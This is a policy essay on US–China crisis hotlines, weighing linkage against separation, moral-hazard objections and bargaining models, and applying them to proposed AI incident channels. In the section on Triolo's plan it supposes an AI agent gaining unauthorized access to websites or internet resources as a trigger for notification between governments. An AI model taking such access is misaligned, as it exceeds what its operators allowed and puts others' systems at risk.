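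All of this applies only loosely to crisis channels. Prospective allies have a common enemy, whereas states connected by a hotline are usually rivals. In the alliance talks, trade was something a hesitant partner wanted. Weapons limits are generally much harder to agree on than a hotline, so adding them would make the deal more attractive only to a government that wanted the limits. Beijing may not want them, since it tends to suspect that American proposals for AI limits are meant to contain it. The additions it would welcome, such as fewer patrols or more chips, would be major concessions for Washington. The difference between the two periods in the alliance data also suggests that an offer helps when the recipient values it.

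### Russia and China on the source of the danger

Russia turned down Sullivan's offer of nuclear talks because it refused to separate them from the war in Ukraine. Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, explained why at his annual press conference in January 2024, after Moscow had sent Washington a formal reply in December. He said Russia saw no basis for discussing strategic stability with a country waging a "hybrid war" against it, and that talks could resume only if the West gave up its policy of undermining Russian security. Lavrov also thought the Americans mainly wanted to inspect Russian nuclear sites again, and he complained that they were asking while Ukraine attacked bases housing Russia's nuclear-capable bombers.

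The point about the bombers is the most serious part of this argument. An attack on such a base damages forces that arms-control treaties count, so the war and the nuclear balance were linked. But Russia did not have to refuse all talks, since the attacks might equally have been a reason to discuss how to prevent escalation. By making the talks depend on the West's whole policy towards it, Russia also asked for far more than the protection of its bases. Lavrov refused a negotiation on arms control and nuclear risk, so we can infer little from his statement about whether Russia would stop using a hotline it already had.

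Chinese officials have applied similar reasoning to crisis channels themselves. By May 2021 the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, had tried and failed three times to arrange talks with General Xu Qiliang, a vice chairman of China's Central Military Commission. Chinese media blamed him for asking for the wrong person. Haenle (2021), in *Why the U.S. and Chinese Militaries Aren’t Talking Much Anymore*, quotes a more political objection from Tan Kefei, a spokesman for the Chinese defence ministry, who said that the United States should not claim to want a hotline while adding to its forces in the Asia-Pacific. China's foreign ministry stated the principle more broadly in July 2024, when it put off arms-control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. The ministry's spokesman said that Washington had to respect China's core interests and create the conditions for dialogue.

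Haenle, who worked on China policy in the White House under two presidents, also talked to Chinese security experts about the reasons. Some see discussions of safe conduct at sea as endorsing American operations near China. Others think military contact weakens deterrence because it reduces uncertainty. But Yang Yi, a former head of strategic studies at China's National Defense University, disagreed and called for high-level exchanges to resume.

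Susan Thornton, a former acting US assistant secretary of state, described a similar logic in an article for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. American officials often cite the agreements with Moscow as a model for "guardrails" with China. She pointed out that Washington and Moscow reached those agreements during détente, when their arsenals were roughly equal and their forces met all over the world. Most of the worrying encounters between American and Chinese forces happen close to China or to areas it claims. China also relies on ambiguity about what it can do and how it would respond, especially over Taiwan. Its leaders fear that Washington would take greater risks if it were surer of either.

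Thornton's history fits the hotline update of 1971 better than the original hotline, which came well before détente. Her account of Beijing's incentives is more persuasive. An American admiral sees a hotline as a way to prevent two ships from colliding, but a Chinese officer who thinks the American ship should not be there may see it as helping that ship to stay. If so, repeating that both sides want to avoid war will do little to persuade the officer, who may believe that the risk of a collision keeps the Americans cautious.

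Linking a channel to the activity that causes the danger is still different from linking it to something else a government wants. A Chinese request to discuss patrols in talks about collisions is an example of the first kind of link. Making those talks depend on arms sales to Taiwan is closer to the second, although Beijing would say that Taiwan is the reason the ships are there. Because almost any dispute between rivals can be described as a cause of their next crisis, a government that accepts the first kind of link needs a way to decide which disputes count, and the phrase "core interests" does not provide one.

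### Limits and red lines for AI

Chris McGuire and Paul Triolo, the two analysts whose plans MacCarthy and Schonander thought too ambitious, both draw such a boundary for AI. They would let safety talks cover how the two countries build or use AI, but each would leave out something China wants.

McGuire's plan for limits on both countries' AI is linkage in the sense that the talks would cover limits on capabilities as well as information sharing. But he would keep export controls out of the talks, treating the dangers of a powerful model and the supply of chips as separate subjects.

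Leaving chip export controls out of the talks makes sense in Washington, where opposition to any deal on chips might make an agreement impossible. But it also removes what is probably the most attractive thing the United States could offer Beijing. China would have to limit its AI in exchange for modest American limits, while export controls continued to slow its progress. Chinese leaders might agree if they feared the technology enough, but they would have little other reason to.

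By late September 2026 McGuire himself seemed not to expect much. At a panel discussion reported by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, he said the limited results of that month's summit might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He argued that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. This view is much closer to MacCarthy and Schonander's proposal than his earlier goal was.

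Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, starts from the crisis channel and adds rules to it. His crisis management mechanism would set red lines on biosecurity, the theft of AI models, and the use of AI by third parties such as non-state groups, as well as on cyber operations and military escalation. Since he sees no political chance of giving China the most capable American models, he too accepts separation where a bargain would require the most from Washington. However, model theft fits oddly on a list of shared dangers because it concerns who owns the technology as well as who might misuse it, and including it could bring the commercial rivalry back into the talks.

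His comments to VOA suggest a more practical reason for tying a channel to some rules. He said one likely trigger for a notification would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. To send such a notice, each government would first need a domestic system requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and would probably need technical staff for this work.

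None of this limits what a company may build, but it is more than a phone line. Once two governments have agreed that a break-in by an AI agent calls for a warning, they have more or less agreed that it should not happen. A list of reportable incidents could become a set of red lines without being negotiated as one. Triolo also told VOA that the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but that its durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Too many rules could make that information harder to protect, because an official who has to show that an incident did not cross a red line may need to reveal more about the model than one who only gives a warning.

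### If the package fails

The obvious objection to linkage is that a channel tied to a wider package fails if the package does. The package can fail before the channel is set up, as the disarmament plans of 1962 did, or years later, when one side breaks another part of the deal. Nixon could accept a delay of some months in arms talks because he had a hotline in the meantime. If he had been withholding the hotline too, the delay would have carried a different kind of risk. Haenle understands why the Chinese military resents American patrols, but he still urges both governments not to freeze crisis communications when they are most needed.

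Supporters of linkage reply that the alternative may be no channel at all, or one that nobody answers. Attaching no conditions to his requests for talks did not help Austin. Contacts between the two militaries had already fallen from a peak of forty-one exchanges in 2014 to fewer than twenty a year during Donald Trump's first administration. A government that sees a channel as a favour to its rival may join only if it gets something in return, and may take more care to maintain an arrangement that also protects something it wants.

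This reply is stronger in some cases than in others. It would have been wrong in 1963, because the hotline became possible soon after Washington stopped offering it as part of a disarmament treaty. It is more plausible for the American and Chinese militaries, who disagree about whether their encounters at sea are potential accidents or the result of one side's policy. On AI, the two governments agreed in September 2026 to create an incident channel without first settling limits on AI, which counts against the claim that only a package deal could have produced one. They have not yet agreed on what to report or how quickly, and China could still ask for something in exchange for agreeing to those details.

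Negotiators can also bargain over several issues together and then sign separate agreements, as Washington and Moscow did when their arms-control delegations worked out the hotline update of 1971. A reluctant government gets its concession at the start, and the channel keeps its own legal basis if the other agreement collapses. But the two governments lose most of the enforcement benefit of linkage, because neither has to fear losing the hotline if it violates the weapons limits.

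## The case that a channel alone invites risk or delays limits

Most advocates on both sides of the debate between separation and linkage think a working crisis channel is worth having, though they disagree about the terms. Other critics are less sure. Some argue that a dependable channel makes provocation safer, so governments provoke their rivals more often. Others fear that making an arms race a little less dangerous will reduce the pressure on governments to limit their weapons. Improving the channel would not resolve either objection and may strengthen both.

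### Seat belts for speeding drivers

*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reports that Chinese leaders think a hotline may lead American commanders to send ships and aircraft closer to China, just as a seat belt may lead a driver to go faster. The paper attributes this account of Beijing's thinking to experts and does not name a Chinese official who used the comparison.

Most of the other vivid versions of this argument also come from Americans describing Chinese views. In 2023 Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's head of policy, said Chinese officials seemed to regard crisis communications as "an excuse for the United States to create more crises", according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon*. Breaking Defense reported that Rear Admiral Mike Studeman, a former commander of the US Office of Naval Intelligence, told an audience that Beijing sees the hotline as an American "safety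 net". Kurt Campbell, a former deputy secretary of state, wrote in Foreign Affairs' *The U.S.-China Crisis Waiting to Happen* (2025) that China sees a code of conduct for military encounters as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" for Washington.

Chinese commentators tend to make a simpler complaint, that the United States causes the danger. *Risky Competition* (International Crisis Group, 2022) quotes an unnamed Chinese analyst as saying, "Don't come, and then it will be safe." Zhang Tuosheng, a researcher at the Grandview Institution, makes much the same complaint in *An Opportunity to Strengthen China-U.S. Crisis Management* (2025), where he says China cannot accept an American approach of creating a risk and then demanding crisis management. His example is the 2022 visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives.

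One can hold Zhang's view without believing that a hotline makes American commanders bolder. A Chinese expert did tell Crisis Group, anonymously, that very clear safety commitments might make American operators less restrained. The evidence for the claim about Beijing's motives therefore comes largely from unnamed Chinese experts and from what Americans say they have heard. The American accounts agree closely, but they come from the same Washington circles and may partly repeat one another.

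### How much bolder would a driver have to be?

A hypothetical example shows how much risky activity must grow before a channel does more harm than good. Suppose American aircraft fly 100 patrols a year near China, one patrol in 100 ends in a collision, and one collision in ten leads to fighting. The expected number of clashes is 100 × 1/100 × 1/10, or 0.1 a year. A hotline that lets officers explain a collision might cut the chance that it leads to fighting to one in twenty, which would halve the expected number of clashes to 0.05. If the Americans then feel safer and fly 150 patrols, the number rises to 0.075, still lower than before the hotline. They would have to fly 200 patrols to cancel out the benefit. In general, if a channel removes a fraction *r* of the risk that an accident escalates, the expected number of clashes rises only if risky activity grows by a factor of more than 1/(1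 − *r*).

Beijing could reasonably object long before that point. At 150 patrols, war is less likely than it was, but there are 50 percent more patrols, and China wants the patrols to stop.

The risk is much higher if the Americans rely on a hotline that nobody answers. They fly 150 patrols because they believe one collision in twenty will lead to fighting, but the true figure is still one in ten. The risk of fighting is then 0.15 a year, 50% higher than with no hotline. Beijing's refusal of a call in February 2023, after the balloon incident, shows that this could realistically happen.

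### Why a state may want some danger to remain

Stokes and Cooper (2020), in *Thinking Strategically About Sino-American Crisis Management Mechanisms*, base a similar warning on the American strategist Thomas Schelling's idea of a "threat that leaves something to chance". A government cannot easily convince anyone that it would start a major war over another state's reconnaissance flight, because it would suffer in the war too. But it can let its pilots fly dangerously close to the aircraft. A pilot might make a mistake, and the incident could then escalate whatever the leaders wanted. The other government has to decide whether the flight is worth that risk.

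The threat works only while some of the outcome is beyond both governments' control. A hotline restores part of that control, so a state that was relying on the danger loses some leverage. This is especially likely for the weaker of two rivals, which has fewer other ways to make the stronger one hesitate. Freeman and McFarland cite Hu Bo of Peking University, who argues that the imbalance in military power makes it harder for China to be as open as the United States.

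Several accounts of Chinese policy fit Schelling's logic. According to a July 2023 article in Foreign Affairs, Beijing wanted Washington to worry about Chinese military behaviour, ask for reassurance and not get it. "They want us to be anxious and nervous," said Michael Green of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*. The same idea appears in the Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a manual based largely on more than fifteen years of crisis simulations and dialogues with Chinese participants. It lists the argument, made in China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), that cultivating uncertainty in Washington helps to deter the United States.

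Stokes and Cooper found that Beijing was selective about where it wanted the uncertainty. By 2020 it had made crisis mechanisms a priority only for direct conventional conflict with the US military. It had resisted extending them to the US and Chinese coast guards or to its maritime militia, the fishing and other civilian boats that help to enforce its claims at sea. It had also avoided similar agreements with nearly all its neighbours, particularly weaker countries that dispute its claims in the South China Sea. Stokes and Cooper attribute the difference to Chinese leaders' doubt that they could control a fight with the Americans and their confidence that they could raise and lower tension with a weaker neighbour as they pleased.

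By 2023 Cooper was saying that Beijing did not want guardrails with the Americans either. He told the Washington Examiner that the Chinese believe such mechanisms are good for the United States and bad for China. The two descriptions are compatible if China's interest in guardrails depends on how likely it thinks a war is. In the last months of Donald Trump's first administration, Chinese leaders feared an American attack. General Li Zuocheng spoke twice with General Mark Milley, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who assured him that none was coming. By mid-2023, according to the article in Foreign Affairs, Beijing thought Washington was too preoccupied with Ukraine to want another war, and it saw less need to talk.

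### The same suspicion in Washington

Stokes and Cooper worry mainly about emboldening China. If its leaders become more certain that the US military will not escalate a crisis, they may take more risks in the "gray zone" of coercion short of open fighting. Stokes and Cooper would therefore choose new mechanisms that restrain Beijing. They would also expand agreements that include China's neighbours before adding more between Washington and Beijing, perhaps even as a precondition, which would be a form of linkage applied when a channel is created. But they do not want to cut existing channels, and they say American officials should answer if the Chinese call.

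Each government thus suspects that a channel would make the other more reckless. Both could be right, because the same channel can make both American and Chinese captains feel safer taking risks. If they are, the channel would have to offset the extra risks taken by both navies.

Some Americans also complained that a rival could use a hotline to deceive them. James Fanell, a former intelligence director of the US Pacific Fleet, told The Washington Times (2020) that China might get the Americans to depend on a channel and then fail to answer during a crisis. Officers could waste the first minutes of an attack trying to get through. Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution thought hotlines could become "vehicles for propaganda and deception" unless the people using them had developed some respect for each other. He also mentioned that deepfakes could let someone imitate a trusted voice.

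These are good reasons not to treat a call as proof of anything and to keep forces on alert during it, but they are weaker reasons to have no line. A government planning a surprise attack can also lie through an ambassador or a press conference. A written channel helps against imitated voices if each side can check who sent the message. Freeman and McFarland support a proposal by the risk analyst Christian Ruhl for a text line on which an official can acknowledge a message without formally replying. The Americans would then at least know whether anyone was receiving their messages.

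### What evidence would show the effect?

To show that channels encourage risk, a researcher would need to count risky encounters before and after a channel opened and estimate how many there would have been without it. Neither Stokes and Cooper nor Freeman and McFarland offer such a count. The US–China record is poorly suited to one because its channels have rarely been dependable. According to the political scientist Robert Pape, the two militaries used the defence telephone link they had agreed on in 2008 only four times up to 2014. A line used so rarely probably did little to embolden anyone.

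The effects of losing a channel are somewhat easier to observe. If a channel makes the Americans bolder, losing it should make them more cautious. China suspended a series of senior military talks in August 2022, and Campbell describes two near misses from the following year. In June 2023 a Chinese warship crossed 150 yards in front of the destroyer USS *Chung-Hoon* in the Taiwan Strait, ignoring its attempts to communicate. In October a Chinese fighter flew within ten feet of an American B-52 bomber at night over the South China Sea. American forces were evidently still operating in both places after the suspension, though they may have operated less than they otherwise would have.

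The longer trend doesn't support the theory either. Crisis Group says the United States increased the tempo of its military activity around the South China Sea and Taiwan under Trump's first administration, while contacts between the US and Chinese militaries fell. Worsening relations probably caused both changes, so the trend doesn't show that contact had been restraining the United States.

The evidence that channels prevent incidents is also limited. Crisis Group reports no major incident between the two militaries since an aircraft collision in 2001. Some experts it interviewed credit the existing mechanisms with making encounters more professional, though it concedes that this is difficult to measure. The first maritime safety agreement, signed in 1998, was already in force when the collision happened.

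It is therefore plausible that a crisis channel encourages risk-taking, but there is very little direct evidence that it does. There is better evidence that many people in Beijing believe it does, and even if they are wrong, that belief gives Chinese officials a reason not to answer.

### Does uncertainty make anyone careful?

Schelling's logic depends on the frightened side becoming cautious, but that side may become suspicious instead. Crisis Group describes an unofficial exercise in which American and Chinese experts responded to the loss of a US reconnaissance plane over a Chinese live-fire drill. The organizers told the Chinese team that its forces had shot the plane down by accident, but did not tell the Americans. When the first call contained little detail, the Americans thought the Chinese were hiding something and began to wonder whether the shooting had been deliberate. The Chinese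 had assumed the Americans already knew it was an accident, and said so only when asked.

This was one simulation, but it shows how keeping a rival uncertain through silence can lead it to prepare to shoot first instead of backing off. Uncertainty also alarmed Beijing in 2020, when it misread American intentions, sought reassurance, and received it through a military channel.

Zhang may offer the best answer to the Chinese objection, because he shares it. Immediately after rejecting the American approach, he proposes more notification, including advance notice of ballistic missile launches, and elsewhere in the article he asks for hotlines that the two sides use more often and that connect faster. His remedy for the seat-belt problem is to agree that crisis management includes preventing crises, and to give prevention more weight than controlling them afterwards. He is not quite alone among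 Chinese scholars. CSIS's *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management* mentions an article by Liu Siwei on the Chinese–Indian border dispute that also recommends more channels and rules.

In practice, this would mean pairing the telephone line with limits on dangerous conduct, like those in an incident agreement. Washington and Beijing have had rules of behaviour for encounters at sea since 2014, but the rules are not binding, and experts from both countries agree that they do not cover either state's territorial sea. In parts of the South China Sea, China claims a territorial sea that the United States does not recognize, so the two navies disagree about whether the rules apply in some of the waters where they most often confront each other.

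The seat-belt argument applies only partly to AI incidents. The government that sends a destroyer through the Taiwan Strait also has access to the hotline. But a company usually decides whether to release an AI agent, and a line between Washington and Beijing is unlikely to reassure it much. The line might reassure the officials who regulate the company. If they expect to be able to explain a break-in by the agent to the other government, they may feel less urgency about making the company prevent it.

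### Risk reduction in place of disarmament

Diplomats have long argued over whether making weapons safer takes the place of getting rid of them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any, and all parties, including the nuclear-armed ones, promised to pursue negotiations in good faith on nuclear disarmament. At the treaty's meetings, states without nuclear weapons have warned that risk reduction, which includes hotlines and launch notifications, must not replace the disarmament they were promised. A nuclear state could adopt every such measure, keep all its warheads and present the result as progress.

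The nuclear states reply that the two efforts complement each other. A false alarm could lead to a nuclear launch this year, whereas disarmament depends on settling rivalries, which may take decades. Governments that have learned to handle small dangers together may also find it easier to negotiate over large ones. The nuclear states are surely right about the immediate danger, and switching off a hotline would not bring disarmament closer. But the states without nuclear weapons are mostly complaining about how long disarmament is taking, and the nuclear states have not answered with a date.

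China has a related complaint about the United States. According to Freeman and McFarland, Beijing sees Washington's interest in crisis communications as a distraction from the political causes of instability. But Beijing wants political concessions that Washington never promised, whereas the states without nuclear weapons want the states that have them to keep a treaty promise.

A channel could delay limits by reducing fear. Fear probably helped produce the test-ban treaty after the Cuban missile crisis. According to the article in Foreign Affairs, a growing number of Chinese strategists think Washington and Beijing will need a comparable confrontation before they can negotiate terms for living together. If they are right, a channel that keeps every crisis small might prevent leaders from becoming frightened enough to compromise.

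As a policy, however, this means leaving people in danger in the hope that a crisis will frighten them into acting and that they will survive it. Campbell thinks the two powers must have the foresight to build channels without going through such a crisis first. Cold War history also gives little support to the idea that channels prevent limits. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline before they signed most of their arms-control treaties, so it was not much of an obstacle, though this sequence does not show that it helped.

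The suspicion still has some basis, because some supporters of a channel, such as the R Street Institute, do not want it to lead to enforceable limits.

### A hotline as a step towards limits on AI

A proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, treats secure channels as an early step towards much tighter restrictions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it can be done safely. The agreement would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also restrict some research and bring into monitored facilities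 any cluster with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign this agreement immediately, so they describe steps that might lead the two countries to it. They call these steps a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The scenario begins with a joint declaration by the two heads of state, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Each country also starts tracking chips and studying how it might verify a later agreement.

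The second stage sets up secure channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials. In the same stage, each government would confidentially tell the other once a year what its most consequential AI systems can do, what hardware they run on and where its data centres are. It would also give notice of large training runs and deployments. The third stage covers negotiations on binding limits and tests of the methods for verifying them, and the agreement takes effect in the fourth. The last two stages cover research on how to build superintelligence safely and then building it.

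The 1963 hotline memorandum, by contrast, mentioned no next stage. An AI channel on that model would carry a warning when something went wrong and otherwise leave both governments free to build what they liked. It would need no list of data centres or training runs, which would make it easier to accept but less useful in preparing for limits. In the staged plan, much of that preparation comes from the disclosures, which give each side a first account that it can later check. A government cannot get this benefit and also keep the secrecy that makes a simple channel attractive.

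A channel that makes leaders comfortable enough to put off limits for five years may also do more harm with AI than with nuclear weapons. Inspectors could still count warheads after such a delay. With AI, Scher and colleagues warn that the longer an agreement takes, the more likely it is that chips will spread, supply chains will become harder to control and AI systems will speed up AI research. Some of these changes could make the limits impossible to verify.

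But at present, a channel is probably not what is delaying limits. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. Withholding a hotline would not create it. Although they want very strict limits, they list AI hotlines between key American and Chinese officials among the measures that governments could begin today, so they do not want to delay the channel until those limits are agreed.

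Two governments would still need a crisis channel if they agreed to strict limits, and they might need it more than they do now. Under the draft agreement, a government that suspects a violation can demand an explanation, and the accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to clarify. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a facility if they had credible evidence that someone was using it to develop superintelligence. A government whose data centre had just been attacked would urgently need to know whether the attack was over.

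The sequence sets no dates and does not oblige the two governments to move from the second stage to the third, so they could open the channel and never go further, as critics of risk reduction fear. To guard against this, they could promise in a separate text to begin talks on limits by a certain date, without making the channel's survival depend on the outcome. Such a promise might not achieve much. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has contained a promise to negotiate for more than half a century, and the states without nuclear weapons still complain about how the nuclear states have kept it.

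## When a threat to close a channel gives leverage

When a government relies on a hotline, its rival may gain leverage by threatening to close it. Whether it does depends mainly on what each side would lose if the line closed. A small model with invented numbers makes the trade-off easier to follow.

### What a channel is worth

Take two rivals, A and B. A channel's yearly value to either of them is the chance of a dangerous incident that year, times the cut in the chance that the incident escalates, times what that government would lose from escalation:

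value = *p* × *r* × *L*

Suppose the chance of an incident in a given year, *p*, is 10%. Half of all incidents would escalate without a channel and 30% with one, so the reduction, *r*, is 20 percentage points. Escalation would do 1,000 units of harm to A and 500 to B. The channel is then worth 0.10 × 0.20 × 1,000 = 20 units a year to A and 10 to B.

### Case one: both governments want the channel

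B now threatens to close the channel for a year unless A makes a concession on something else, such as a tariff. If A were certain that B meant it, A would accept any loss smaller than 20 to keep the channel open. In theory, B has leverage because A would lose twice as much as B from a closure.

But if A refuses, B can either drop the demand and lose nothing, or close the channel and lose 10 without winning the concession. B does better to drop the demand. A can work this out in advance, so it refuses. If B closes the channel anyway, the two governments together lose 30.

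Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described this kind of threat as one that the threatener has no incentive to carry out before or after the event. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, reached the same result with a formal model in which the threatener cannot bind itself to act if the victim refuses to pay. In that model, the threatener gains nothing from a threat that would be costly to carry out.

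A threat can still work if A doubts that B will carry it out. If A thinks there is a 30% chance that B will close the channel, A expects to lose 6 by refusing and would make a concession that loses it 5. B therefore has a strong incentive to raise A's estimate of that chance.

### How B can make the threat believable

Schelling argues that a negotiator gains power by giving up freedom of choice. He imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and makes an enforceable bet with someone else that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The buyer is then better off walking away from any higher price, so the seller has to take his offer or leave it. A government cannot easily make such a bet about closing a hotline, but it can stake its reputation or its leaders' standing at home on the threat.

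Reputation matters when the two governments expect to bargain again. Say B demands a concession that would leave A worse off by 6 a year and B better off by 6. A refuses, and B closes the channel for a year and loses 10. If A then gives in every year, B recovers its loss within two years. But A can reason the same way. It loses 20 during the closure, but if its refusal ends the demands, it is better off by the fourth year. If both hold out, they lose a total of 30 for each year the channel stays closed. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, finds this problem in repeated games of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Repetition helps cooperation in many games, but here each driver may refuse to swerve now to make the other swerve in later rounds.

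Domestic pressure can make a threat believable even in a single dispute. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a leader who incurs "audience costs" by backing down, and these rise as a public confrontation goes on. If B's leader would lose the equivalent of 15 by retreating from a public threat but only 10 by closing the channel, closing it becomes the better choice. A should then take the threat seriously and make any concession that leaves it less than 20 worse off. Scholars still dispute how often audiences punish a leader for an empty threat, and in a one-party state the audience that matters may be a few senior officials whom foreigners cannot observe.

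This method also requires publicity. Schelling points out that a reputation is at stake only if others can see both the original demand and the final outcome. B commits itself by announcing that it is closing a hotline, but a private warning that it may not pick up the phone next time commits it to very little. If A's leader has promised voters never to make concessions to keep the channel open, a public threat can leave both leaders committed to incompatible positions, and the line closes although neither government wanted that.

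B may do better with smaller threats. In Schelling's example, a donor that threatens to end all foreign aid may not be believed, since the break would hurt both sides, but it can plausibly cut the aid a little after each misuse of funds. In the model, B loses about 0.2 from a one-week closure and A loses about 0.4. B could skip a review meeting, then stop answering test messages, then close the line for a week, and A would learn at each step that B was willing to accept some loss.

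In *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, Schwarz and Sonin (2004) give a more formal reason to take such threats seriously. In their model, an aggressor that cannot commit to carrying out a costly, all-or-nothing threat gains nothing by making it. But the aggressor can instead take a visible action that carries a small probability of war, and repeat it if no war follows. The victim may then end up making a stream of payments, even though a war would harm both sides. Schwarz and Sonin compare this to a manager who can get more work out of an employee with small penalties than with the single threat of dismissal.

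Closing a crisis channel resembles this second kind of threat. Closure by itself harms nobody. In the model, a year's closure adds only a 2% chance of an escalation that the channel would have prevented (10% × 20%). B can close the line, show that it will run this risk, and most likely still be at peace a year later, able to make the same threat again. B's threat may therefore be credible even though closure would hurt B as well. But Schwarz and Sonin show only that such payments are possible, and A still has to believe that B will keep taking the risk.

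B therefore has leverage in case one if A expects a closure to harm it more than the concession would, and believes that B would rather close the line than back down. A must also expect to gain something by conceding. B does not want to close a channel it values, but it can make another demand next month, so a single large concession may not stop the threats for long.

### Why separate agendas protect a shared channel

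Schelling's essay ends with two games. In the first, neither player has a threat to make. In the second, both players prefer the same outcome, so they have nothing to bargain over. When the same two players face both games together, one can threaten to spoil the second unless he gets his way in the first. A hotline that both governments want is like the second game, and a tariff dispute can serve as the first.

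His remedies resemble what advocates of separation recommend. A player who fears such a threat can try to keep the two games off the same agenda. If he cannot, he can give each game to a different agent whose pay depends only on the result of that game. Negotiators with authority to discuss only cheese and automobiles cannot easily respond to a threat about some other tariff. Similarly, a hotline officer with no authority over trade cannot grant a caller a trade concession.

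These arrangements make extortion harder, but they don't prevent it. B's president can still call A's president, mention the tariff and the hotline in the same conversation, and order the line closed. Separation helps most if A also has a settled policy of refusing to make concessions to keep the channel open, and B knows it. Then B can expect nothing from carrying out the threat except a loss of 10.

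### Case two: only A wants the channel

Now suppose B believes that the channel emboldens A, as some Chinese officials are said to believe about the United States. B still gains 10 from the lower risk of escalation, but it puts the harm from A's bolder patrols at 15, so it values the channel at minus 5. A still values the channel at 20, but B refuses it if A offers nothing else.

A then offers a concession that lowers its own payoff by 8 a year and raises B's by 8. A is left with 20 − 8 = 12, and B with −5 + 8 = 3. Both prefer this deal to having no channel, and they would not have reached it by discussing the channel alone. With these numbers, any concession that lowers A's payoff by less than 20 and raises B's by more than 5 would work. Sebenius described this effect in his work on adding issues.

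| Yearly result | A | B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case one: channel open, no concession | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Case one: A concedes 6 to keep it open | 14 | 16 | 30 |
| Case one: B closes the channel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Case two: B refuses the channel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Case two: channel with no concession | 20 | −5 | 15 |
| Case two: channel with a concession of 8 | 12 | 3 | 15 |

Schelling explains that the concession usually has to come from another subject because some agreements are hard to divide and the parties may have no acceptable way to pay each other. For example, two neighbours may each think a scout troop is worth only eight hours of his time a week, when running it takes one scoutmaster ten. One could run the troop while the other did five hours of the scoutmaster's gardening, but Schelling thinks it far from certain that they would agree. Governments also rarely pay each other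 cash for hotlines, and a promise to fly fewer patrols may be the nearest substitute.

If A hands over the whole concession on the first day, B can keep it and then close the channel, which saves B 5 a year. B keeps the channel open only while A can take the concession back. If the concession is a limit on patrols, A can resume the flights. Advanced chips can't be taken back once they are shipped, although A could spread the deliveries over several years.

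The theory supports making the concession in instalments. In case two, B would benefit from closing the channel once it had received the whole concession. Shavell and Spier studied threats of this kind, which the threatener gains from carrying out. When everyone knows the game will end after a fixed number of rounds, the victim pays nothing and the threatener acts. When the game has no fixed end, the victim can prevent this by paying a little at a time, because the threatener does not want to lose the later payments. An expiry date could therefore endanger a channel that depends on a concession. Suppose A makes a concession each January and the deal ends after five years. B has no reason to keep the line open after the fifth concession, so A, expecting this, will not make it. A then has the same reason to withhold the fourth.

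Another disadvantage of linkage for A is that B has less to lose by carrying out a threat than a government that wants the channel for its own sake. Under the deal, B would lose 3 by closing the channel, since it would give up a concession worth 8 and escape a harm of 5. In case one it would have lost 10. B may therefore be tempted to ask for 10 next year instead of 8. A can increase B's loss from closing the channel by offering a larger concession from the start. A concession of 15 would leave B with 10 to lose, as in case one, but would leave A with only 5.

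*The Politics of Linkage* by Stein (1980) distinguishes linkage by threat from mutual linkage, and the difference affects whether a crisis channel should be kept separate from other disputes. If both governments value the channel, linking it to another dispute brings no added benefit and exposes it to a threat of closure, so separation is the better policy. If only one values it, linkage may be the only way to get the channel opened, though the other government will need a continuing reason to keep it open.

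### Changing the chance of an incident

The answer can change even if neither government changes its view of the other. If the chance of an incident in case two rises from 10% to 20% and everything else stays the same, the channel becomes worth 40 to A. B's gain from a lower risk of escalation doubles to 20. If B still puts the harm from bolder patrols at 15, the channel is worth 5 to B, and B would accept it without any concession.

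B benefits from the channel only when the chance of an incident is above 15%. At 16%, B would lose only 1 by closing it, so even a small gain in reputation could make the threat worth carrying out. The fact that both governments value a channel therefore doesn't show that it is safe from hostage-taking.

If the chance of an incident falls to 5%, the channel is worth 10 to A and minus 10 to B. A will not concede more than 10 and B will not accept less, so no deal can now benefit both. The original concession of 8 leaves B worse off by 2, so B withdraws. With these numbers, no bargain works below 5%. Between 5% and 15% the channel needs a concession, and above 15% both governments want it without one.

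This fits American accounts that Beijing valued military contact more when it feared an attack in late 2020 and less when it thought Washington was preoccupied with Ukraine. It also suggests that a period of fear is a good time to set up a separate channel, and that a linked channel may be most likely to lapse when relations are calm. But the result depends on B's dislike of the patrols staying at 15. If incidents became more likely because there were more patrols, B's dislike would probably rise too, and B might never want the channel.

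### What the model leaves out

A and B know each other's numbers, but real governments do not, so a government that wants a channel can pretend to dislike it. If B in case one persuaded A that it valued the channel at minus 5 instead of 10, it could collect the concession of 8 and end up with 18, while A would have 12 instead of 20. To keep up the pretence, B might have to go without the channel for a year and lose 10, but two years of concessions would more than make up for that.

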